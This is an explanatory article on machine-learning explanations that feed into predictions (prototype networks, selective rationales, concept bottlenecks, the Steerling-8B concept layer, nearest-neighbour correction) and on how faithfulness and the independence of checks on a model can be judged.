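# Explanations that change a model's predictions, and whether they can still serve as a check on it

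## How an explanation can enter a prediction

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is information about why a system gave its answer, such as the words in a review that weighed most heavily, a few similar cases from the training data, or a paragraph of reasoning. Many systems compute the explanation after the answer, to help whoever has to act on that answer. In others, the explanation comes earlier and can change the answer. Engineers then use the same explanation both to improve the prediction and to let a person judge it, and researchers disagree about how well it can serve the second purpose when it is also used for the first.

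*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses two neural networks to identify birds. For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the first network, which distinguishes 200 species, assigned 57% to indigo bunting, 24% to blue grosbeak and 16% to lazuli bunting, so on its own it would have been wrong. The second network, a comparator, estimates whether two images belong to the same class. It compared the photograph with one stored training image from each of the most likely species and gave indigo bunting a score of 0.00, blue grosbeak 0.36 and lazuli bunting 0.98. The system then multiplied each probability by the corresponding score. The results were roughly zero for indigo bunting, 0.09 for blue grosbeak and 0.16 for lazuli bunting, so the label changed to lazuli bunting. The system can show a user the same stored images as the reasons for its answer.

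### Explanations after the answer and on the way to it

Let x be the input, y the answer and e the explanation. In the post-hoc case, a classifier f computes y = f(x), and a separate procedure E then computes e = E(f, x). If the bird system had given "indigo bunting" as its final answer and then retrieved the indigo buntings in its training set that most resembled the photograph, those pictures would have been a post-hoc explanation. Replacing them with pictures of ducks would not have changed the label, because f does not use e.

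Developers can choose post-hoc examples in ways that reflect the model more or less closely. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that distances between raw inputs mostly reflect the data, whereas distances between the model's internal representations also reflect which inputs the model treats as similar. Even then, a person may misread why two examples were matched. Shown two red, round objects, they may think the model relied on colour when it relied on shape.

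When the explanation is placed in series, the formula becomes y = h(e(x)). One stage builds the explanation e(x) from the input x, and a second stage, h, predicts from the explanation alone. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents image classifiers of this kind. They rank the training images by overall similarity to the input, reorder the closest 50 by matching small patches, and take the most common class among the top 20 as the label. Here e(x) is the list of 20 labelled images and h counts votes, so replacing enough of the images changes the label. Prototype networks, which score an image by its similarity to stored representations of training examples or their parts, work similarly.

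The guarantee applies only to the full explanation, which users of those classifiers did not see. They saw at most five images, all from the winning class, while the vote used twenty. The stage that builds e(x) also has access to the whole input. A plain nearest-neighbour version of the system labelled a photograph of an ibex as a parachute because its clouds and blue sky resembled parachute scenes. The retrieved pictures determined that label, but a viewer would have had to guess that the sky connected them to the photograph.

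The bunting system works by combination. For each candidate species k, it multiplies the classifier's probability f_k(x) by the comparator's score s(x, e_k), where e_k is the stored image for that species. The predicted species y is the one with the largest product. Editing the explanation can therefore change the answer, but the classifier's probabilities limit the effect. With the numbers above, lazuli bunting remains the answer as long as its score exceeds 0.54. Replacing its stored image with a less typical one that scores 0.50 changes the answer to blue grosbeak. If the classifier had given lazuli bunting 5% instead of 16%, its product would have been smaller than the grosbeak's even with a perfect score of 1.

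Much of the information behind the answer therefore doesn't come from the stored images. The classifier's probabilities go directly into the product. The classifier also chooses which ten species get a comparison, and its internal features determine which training image counts as nearest within each species. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores show how the system re-ranked the labels but don't explain the classifier's first ranking.

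In the remaining arrangement, a language model writes out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before its answer, and then answers with both the question and the reasoning in its input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes this as drawing e from p(e | x) and then drawing y from p(y | x, e) (letters changed to match the ones above). Editing e can shift the probabilities of the possible answers by a lot or hardly at all. One of the paper's tests replaces all of the reasoning with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that text to reach it.

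A model can predict an answer without using the explanation because it still has the input x. In a typical language model, each new token can depend on every token before it, as Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlation or Causation*. They distinguish four structures by what affects the answer. In a causal chain, the question shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer. In a common-cause structure, the question shapes both, and the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. Under full connection, both the question and the reasoning affect the answer. In isolation, changing either one leaves the answer the same, which looks more like recall. To tell these structures apart, they hold the question constant and substitute random reasoning, then hold the reasoning constant and add a line to the question that favours a wrong answer. Some newer models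 also think at length before writing a shorter set of steps, and the long thinking can affect the answer without passing through those steps.

Information can also reach the prediction through the explanation without being stated in it. For example, a remark in the question that a professor favours option A may bias the reasoning, and therefore the answer, towards A, even if the reasoning never mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, which raises the question of what "faithful" means.

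### Faithfulness and its stand-ins

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the answers whose highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights are by design unrelated to how the system decided. They add that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, which applies to every system that puts the explanation in the prediction path. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree than keep producing counterexamples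 to show that no method is completely faithful.

It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is, since nobody can observe the model's true process directly and compare the two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and their results can differ from one task or model to another.

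One family of proxies at least has exact definitions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, take a classifier f and an explanation function e, and draw a fresh input x′ from whatever distribution of inputs the system meets in use. They define

- consistency at x: the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x);
- sufficiency at x: the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation e(x) also applies to x′.

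Averaging over x gives a figure for the whole system. The running example is a classifier that names the type of landscape in a photograph, with explanations such as "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that photographs with the same explanation get the same label. Sufficiency is stricter. It requires any photograph with a zebra in it to get the same label as the photographs explained by "contains a zebra", even if the system explained that photograph by a baobab tree.

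Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the same explanation. In an invented example, 100 photographs contain a zebra. For 80 of them, the system gives the zebra as its explanation and savannah as its label. The other 20 also contain a baobab, and for those the system gives the baobab as its explanation and dry forest as its label. All the photographs with the zebra explanation have the same label, so its consistency is 1. Only 80 of the 100 photographs that contain a zebra are labelled savannah, so its sufficiency is 0.8.

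A system arranged in series with a fixed h is always perfectly consistent, because h gives equal answers for equal explanations. It is not necessarily sufficient, and the zebra classifier could be an example of such a system that isn't. When a system is arranged in combination, even consistency can fail. Two photographs may retrieve the same stored birds and still get different labels, because the classifier's probabilities differ.

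When an explanation is a stored example, "applies" can also be defined in more than one way. Dasgupta and colleagues offer two rules: a stored example applies to x′ if it is the nearest one in the collection, or if it lies within a set distance. A person can hardly check the first rule without the whole collection. A worse problem arises when every input gets its own explanation, as when a system highlights every word of a document. No finite sample can then establish whether the explanations are consistent, and written reasoning probably comes close to that extreme.

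High marks on both measures would still not prove faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If the landscape classifier really responds to yellow grass, and every zebra in the data stands on yellow grass, then "contains a zebra" passes both tests perfectly. A batch of zoo photographs would expose it. Dasgupta and colleagues themselves stress that the scores belong to a particular population of inputs, so that an account of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials might do in North America and fail in Australia. (Researchers in language processing also use "sufficiency" for something else, namely how far a model keeps its prediction when it receives only the highlighted words.)

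### When a check is independent

Someone who oversees a predictor wants evidence that does not go wrong whenever the predictor does. People call such evidence independent, but the word can mean at least three things. The evidence may have a separate route, meaning it plays no part in producing the decision. It may come from a model with separate training, which used different data and different starting weights. Or it may have separate errors, meaning it does not tend to fail on the same inputs as the predictor.

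The comparator in the bird system lacks a separate route, since its scores go into the label. It was not trained separately either, because it started from the classifier's image features and learned from pairs of images that the classifier's predictions had helped to select. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the two networks do not strictly meet the independence condition for a product of experts. Still, the comparator was right about the lazuli bunting when the classifier was wrong, so it did not share the classifier's error on that photograph.

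Suppose another laboratory trains a bird network from scratch on its own photographs, and an overseer consults it only after the label is final. The new network is then separate from the original in both route and training. The two networks may still make the same mistake if blue plumage looks black against a bright sky in both collections of photographs. If someone multiplies the new network's scores into the label, only its training remains separate.

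Separate errors are the hardest of these to read off an organisation chart. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that asks for technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build a system and those who verify it. Two firms can satisfy all of that, license the same AI model and share its blind spots. Ghanem writes b(x) for the chance that the builder errs on input x and t(x) for the chance that the checker misses the error. If the two fail independently on any given input, the share of errors that gets past both is

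P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E averages over inputs. The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose half of all photographs are backlit. The classifier errs on 40% of those and on none of the rest, while the checker misses half of the errors in backlit photographs and would miss a tenth elsewhere. Their average rates are 20% and 30%, which multiply to 6%. The true escape rate is 10%, because all the errors fall where the checker is weakest. Independence in this sense belongs to a pair, and the same checker may have it with one builder and lack it with another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that supervise each other. People are not exempt: a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view has, on Ghanem's account, given up some independence.

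### What an overseer may want from an explanation

How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose, which is most often to catch wrong answers. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness largely doesn't matter. They give the example of a system that is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws a path, the user can check the answer in seconds by tracing the line, whether the system found that path before or after it answered. However, a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that no path exists, and for many tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation lets a person check the answer quickly.

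An overseer may instead want to catch right answers that the system reached for bad reasons. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the classic example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it. Checking Hans's answers would not have exposed this, because they were correct. Catching such cases requires faithful explanations. Fok and Weld, who limit their argument to decisions on single cases, allow that faithful explanations may well help with debugging or with predicting how a system will generalise.

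A person affected by a decision may also want to contest it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, states that the explanation must enable the customer "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The European Union's AI Act also has a provision on explaining individual decisions, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is especially harmful in such settings. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who takes a model's stated reasons for reoffending risk to be its real ones. A customer could likewise use an appeal to dispute a factor that never affected the score. If the answer depends on both the explanation and something else, as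 it does with the stored birds and the classifier's probabilities, a customer might disprove the stated reason without changing the decision.

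## Predicting from the explanation itself

If a credit score were computed only from its stated reasons, a customer could undermine the score by disproving one of them. Some researchers want every high-stakes system to work this way. They argue that an explanation computed after the prediction may misdescribe the model, so engineers should build models that compute the prediction from the explanation.

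### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defended this position in a widely cited paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. People often explain a black box by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and someone facing a single decision can't tell whether that decision is in the 10%.

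Even an imitation that agrees nearly every time can describe the wrong mechanism. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race still carried weight in that model after it accounted for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. (This doesn't settle whether the scores are fair.)

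Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected a classifier. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

The claim that explanations "must be wrong" is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model, and it doesn't cover every post-hoc statement. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan" can be exactly right about a black box, and anyone with access can check it by running the model again with the lower figure. Rudin's objection to such statements is instead that the smallest change that matters can differ from person to person, and that knowing it gives a judge or lender little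 help in weighing facts the model never received.

At least for tables of data with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that interpretable models predict less well. A program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules for predicting arrest within two years, and found a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. With so many entries, a 1% typing error rate would put a mistake in more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires.

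Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such models. A finite set of data usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, a group that statisticians call a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the same fact against post-hoc methods. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same case, so even a perfect account of one describes only the model that training happened to produce.

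The Rashomon argument implies that an accurate, interpretable model is likely to exist, but it doesn't show how to find one. Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard. She suggests that regulators should forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

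Most of this evidence comes from tabular data. A short list of rules about pixels would explain nothing, because a pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin instead starts from how experts justify their judgements to each other, often by pointing to part of the picture and saying what it resembles.

### Predicting from similar parts

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built this habit into a network called ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps.

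1. An encoder, which is an ordinary image network without its final layers, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, z, that describes one patch of the picture.
2. The network stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species. A prototype p is a list of numbers of the same length as z. For every cell and every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² between them and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The similarity is highest when the two match exactly and falls towards zero as they move apart.
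3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 cells. This measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the photograph.
4. A linear layer multiplies these 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the largest total is the prediction.

For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head and the wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, those two matches alone would give the species 10.9 points. A user can see the stored patches, the matching regions of the new photograph and the points each match contributed. Rudin describes these as "the actual computations of the model".

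The review *This looks like what?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for calling the design inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but the third depends on training, which has three stages.

In the first stage, the encoder and the prototypes change while the final weights stay fixed. Each species has a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on everyone else's. Training minimises

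classification error + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The cluster cost is the average squared distance between a training image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species. Reducing it ensures that a typical photograph of a blue jay has at least one patch close to a blue jay prototype. The separation cost is minus the corresponding distance to the nearest prototype of any other species, so reducing it pushes patches away from the wrong prototypes. Suppose a blue jay prototype came to represent a twig. Photographs of other birds on twigs would match it closely, which would raise the separation cost and, through the weight of −0.5, count against the correct species. Training therefore favours parts that distinguish one species from the rest.

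After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest patch encoding from the training images of the same species. Each prototype is then the network's encoding of a patch of a real photograph, and the system can display that patch. An earlier design used a decoder to draw pictures of its prototypes, but it failed to produce realistic ones when trained on natural images.

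Projection could damage the predictions, since it moves the prototypes after the network has learned to use them. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species has a large enough lead. The guarantee requires a lead of at least 2m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. With ten prototypes per species, this is always more than 13.8 points, so the guarantee covers only fairly confident predictions.

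The third stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty on any weight that connects a species to another species' prototypes. Most of the penalised weights shrink from −0.5 to about zero. The penalty is meant to discourage reasoning by elimination, where the network favours one species because the bird lacks the parts of another.

In the original tests, which used image networks that are now old, any loss of accuracy was modest. Depending on the encoder, ProtoPNet ranged from 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the same network without prototypes to 3.5 points less accurate. However, users normally see only the strongest matches, and *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that images with different predictions can share the same displayed explanation.

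### Predicting from selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola applied a similar idea to text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One network, the generator, reads a whole document and marks each word 1 or 0. A second network, the predictor, receives only the words marked 1 and predicts from them. These words are called a selective rationale.

Suppose a beer review reads "pours a deep amber but smells of wet cardboard", and the system has to predict the reviewer's rating for smell. If the generator selects "smells of wet cardboard", the predictor never receives the word "amber". Changing "amber" to "gold" can affect the predicted rating only by changing which words the generator selects.

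Nobody has to highlight the right words in advance. The two networks learn together by minimising

prediction error + λ₁ · Σ z_t + λ₂ · Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|,

where z_t is the mark on word t. The first penalty counts the selected words and keeps the rationale short. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence involve two switches, while four scattered ones involve eight. Without these penalties, the generator could pass on the entire document and the rationale would explain nothing.

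### Correcting a concept

With prototypes and selected words, users still have to work out which property mattered. A concept bottleneck instead makes the prediction from properties that people named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on grading the severity of osteoarthritis and identifying bird species.

The model has two parts. A concept encoder φ takes the input x and estimates a value for each concept, c = φ(x). A label predictor ψ then computes the answer from those values alone, y = ψ(c). The training data must therefore include the correct concept values for each example as well as the correct answer.

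In an invented version of the osteoarthritis task, the concepts are bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The label predictor computes

severity = 0.4 + 0.8 · spurs + 2 · narrowing.

For one X-ray, the encoder estimates 0.9 for spurs and 0.1 for narrowing, which gives a severity of 1.32. A radiologist sees that the joint space is clearly narrow and changes the narrowing value to 1, which raises the severity to 3.12. Replacing an estimated concept with the right value and rerunning the label predictor is called an intervention. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

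How well an intervention works depends on how the model was trained. In independent training, the encoder learns to estimate the concepts, while the label predictor learns separately from their true values. The label predictor therefore learns what a true 1 for narrowing implies, which is the kind of value a radiologist supplies. But in normal use it receives the encoder's imperfect estimates, which were not in its training data. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error. The label predictor can adapt to the encoder's usual errors, which may help when nobody intervenes. However, if the encoder usually gives 0.6 to a joint that a radiologist would score 1, the label predictor may treat 0.6 as severe and overcorrect when the value is changed to 1. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the training methods made different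 trade-offs between accuracy with and without corrections.

Supporters regard intervention as a check that post-hoc explanations cannot offer. A radiologist may notice that a saliency map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, but redrawing the map does not change the grade. With a bottleneck, the radiologist can correct a concept and see whether the grade changes. If the grade becomes right, the mistake was in the concept the encoder predicted from the image. If the grade is still wrong when every concept is right, the fault lies in the label predictor or the list of concepts. Models that learn to predict concepts only as a side task do not allow this check, because the answer is not computed from the concepts and correcting one has no effect.

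Madsen and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. An explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it, to within a tolerance ξ:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

In the invented example, narrowing has a weight of 2, so raising it from 0.1 to 1 should add 1.8 to the severity, and it does. With a linear label predictor, ξ is zero. This match follows from the arithmetic and would be just as exact if the encoder's narrowing score reflected the brand of the X-ray machine instead. The evidence that the encoder was wrong came from the radiologist, who looked at the image separately. Intervention lets that outside judgement change the prediction directly, but someone still has to supply it.

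Researchers can also change an internal value in an ordinary network and observe the output. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, accept that such experiments are more faithful than other post-hoc methods, but object that the results are so fine-grained that they rarely add up to an account of the model's behaviour. Experimenters also have to find which internal values represent narrowing, whereas the developers of a bottleneck assign one to it in advance. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic only if its interpretable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer.

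With the bottleneck, two bird species with identical values for every listed concept will always get the same scores, however different they look. Many later designs therefore add a side channel, so that the label predictor computes y = ψ(c, u), where u carries unnamed information. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic, but say that they trade some structural fidelity for capability. A correction to c is then combined with whatever u contributes, which may outweigh it, much as the stored images in the bird system were combined with the classifier's own probabilities.

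### A language model with a concept layer

A list of concepts that is enough for knees won't be enough for text that can be about anything. The most ambitious attempt to scale the idea up is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs described in a 2026 paper by Madsen and colleagues. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, in any order within a block, instead of always producing the next word.

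An ordinary language model turns its input into an internal state h, and a final linear layer converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling places a concept module between the two, which replaces h with a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ combines named concepts, û combines unnamed concepts that the model developed for itself, and ε is the residual, or whatever is left of h. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned direction, and its contribution is the product of the two. Because the final layer is linear, the score for any token splits exactly into contributions from each named concept, each unnamed concept and the residual. The library has 33,732 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. After the main training run, the developers limited the module to the 32 strongest named and 128 strongest unnamed concepts, so that a user who wants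 to know why a token scored highly has at most 160 contributions to inspect, plus the residual.

No suitable library existed, so Guide Labs built one with language models. One model produced about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. An automated process then grouped, filtered and named the tags, and a smaller model applied the resulting concepts to about 11 billion passages for training. To test the names, the team asked people to label concepts from lists of their most characteristic words. In separate blind ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic labels averaged 3.98, the human ones 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. The test used a sample of concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't certify each one.

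Training adds three losses to the usual language-modelling loss. The first trains the module to detect the named concepts that the annotator found in a passage. The second trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, so that little remains for the residual. The third discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. Early in training, the developers also fed the correct named concepts into the module in place of the model's estimates, as in independent training, to limit leakage (concept values carrying information beyond their names). They gradually stopped doing this because the correct concepts aren't supplied when the model is in use.

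#### How much of the prediction goes through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" as the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. It was 0.876 before the model learned to follow instructions and 0.893 afterwards. Both figures include unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts that a person could read is smaller.

The concept contribution also ignores signs, so it can be high even when the concepts cancel out. If the named concepts add 3 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 0.75, the concept contribution is 6/6.75, or 0.89, but the whole net score comes from the residual. This is an extreme case, but it shows that 0.893 is not the fraction of answers that concepts decide. Named and unnamed concepts also became less separate during instruction training, with the measure of their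 overlap rising from 1.5 to 2.9.

The developers kept the residual as a compromise. Removing it would raise the concept contribution to 1 by construction, but when they tried this in a smaller model, it lost too much capability. Instead, they randomly switched off parts of the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it. By Gao and colleagues' criterion, Steerling is an intrinsically interpretable model with a side channel.

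#### What it costs

To isolate the effect of the concept module, the team trained small models of various sizes with and without it. They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed penalty rather than one that grows with scale. The largest run with the module used about 1/250 as much computation as Steerling, so applying the conclusion to large models is a long extrapolation. Steerling reached a loss of 2.72, which is reasonably close to, but slightly worse than, the 2.61 predicted by a curve fitted to the small runs.

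Comparisons with other developers' models are less flattering, and harder to interpret.

| Model | Base version, average of seven benchmarks | Instruction-trained version, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues stress that the rival base models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models were also trained on different data, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the concept module. After instruction training, Steerling is 18 to 22 points behind the three strongest models, much further than the paper's summary of "competitive" suggests. All of these models are small by current standards. No one has yet shown that such a module could be added to a leading model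 with little loss in performance, although Madsen and colleagues think their results make it feasible.

#### Whether the model responds to corrections

Steerling also allows an unusually direct test of intervention in a language model. To steer it towards a concept, the developers add that concept's own direction to the internal state at several layers before the module. They tried this on 72 concepts near the end of the main training run, and another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for quality. The concept appeared more strongly with steering than when the developers described it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality was lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, which the developers link to rarer concepts.

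They attribute both problems to the model's training, which never included injected concepts and so never taught it to respond to them. An additive layer guarantees how a token's score changes when someone edits a concept inside the module, but not that the rest of the network will respond as intended to a change made earlier, or that the text will still read well. Edits inside the module can also have side effects. Subtracting the concept of academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of publishing words, but it raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which pointed in the opposite direction from the concept. The developers had to add a rule that blocks such increases.

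They then added four short training phases in which the model practised responding to injected concepts. With these and the other changes in that round, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. The combined score, which penalises a weak result on either measure, reached 1.148, just short of the 1.156 that prompting had achieved on the earlier version.

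## Using an explanation to correct the model

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks require engineers to build a model around its explanations, which often makes it somewhat less accurate. Other methods keep an existing model and use explanations to correct its answers. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "indigo bunting", and a search of the training data finds that the most similar photographs nearly all show lazuli buntings. Those photographs could help a user judge the label, but they are also evidence about which bird is in the picture. A system that displays them and keeps its original label leaves that evidence unused.

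This argument is strongest when the model is nearly right, as it often is. The best bird classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used in *PCNN* put the correct species first for 86% of test photographs, in its top two for 93% and in its top ten for nearly 99%. So for most of its errors, the correct species was on a short list but not ranked first. Birdwatchers choose among likely species by comparing the bird with pictures in a field guide, and a computer can do the same. Someone who only wants to know the species also gains more from a corrected label than from a faithful explanation of the wrong one.

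### Letting similar examples vote

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes an early system of this kind. Each layer of a neural network represents an image as a list of numbers. At every layer, the method finds the 75 training images with the most similar representations. For each possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label. It then compares this count with counts for held-out images, which measure how many of their neighbours differ from their known correct label. The label's score is the share of held-out images whose count is at least as high. The method predicts the label with the highest score.

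In an invented example, the network has four layers, so each image has 300 neighbours. For an ordinary photograph of a panda, 30 of them are not pandas. If 80% of the held-out images had at least 30 disagreeing neighbours, "panda" scores 0.8. Suppose someone then alters the photograph slightly to fool the network, and the neighbours become 160 school buses, 100 pandas and 40 other things. "School bus" has the fewest disagreeing neighbours, 140, so the system gives that answer. But if only 3% of the held-out images had at least 140, the answer scores 0.03, a sign that the training data barely support it. Papernot and McDaniel call this score the prediction's credibility.

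Replacing the network's own answer with the neighbours' answer hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The benefit was a clearer warning when an image was unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel used distorted images, or images from classes missing from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

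Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used the nearest training examples to make a prediction only when the model was unsure. Their language models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If the model's highest probability exceeded a threshold, they kept its prediction. Otherwise, they took a weighted vote among the closest training examples. An example at distance d had a weight proportional to exp(−d/T), where T controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

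With a threshold of 0.74, a model that gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 keeps that answer even if every neighbour is labelled "neutral". If the probability is 0.7, the answer depends only on the neighbours' labels. A user might see the same neighbours in both cases, but in the first they are a post-hoc explanation of an answer they did not affect.

The fallback helped most on a test that people had written to defeat earlier models, where it raised one language model's accuracy from 44.4% to 47.9% and another's from 47.2% to 48.5%. On the three other tests, no model gained more than half a point. On one of these, which targets models that rely on overlapping words, the fallback helped the model BERT with the harder cases, in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. BERT's overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so the fallback must have caused about as many errors on the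 other cases as it fixed.

Using the neighbours to find faults in the data gave more impressive results. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of 1,666 training examples. They then flagged a training example whenever it was the nearest neighbour of a new input and its label differed from the model's prediction for that input. This found 73% of the mislabelled examples, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. A disagreement can therefore mean that either the model's prediction or the example's label is wrong, and a system that always uses the example's label will repeat any labelling mistakes.

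### Matching parts of images

A similar image can also mislead when its label is correct. In one case, a vote among neighbouring images misclassified an ibex as a parachute because of clouds and blue sky. Nguyen and colleagues built two-stage classifiers in 2022 to prevent such matches by comparing small patches of the images before the vote.

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr both divide each image into a grid of 49 patches. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the patches of one image as piles of earth and finds the way to move them onto the patches of the other with the least work, where moving earth between similar patches takes less work. It scores the two images by the five pairs of patches that exchange the most earth. CHM-Corr first uses another network to find which patch in the stored image corresponds to each patch in the input. It then picks out the important patches in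 the input and adds up the similarities of the five best-matching pairs. Both versions use only five pairs in the score, so the system can draw all of them for the user.

The table gives the percentage of images that each method labelled correctly.

| Test images | Original classifier | Plain neighbour vote | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
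| Black-and-white sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| Photographs with a misleading sticker | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| Birds | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

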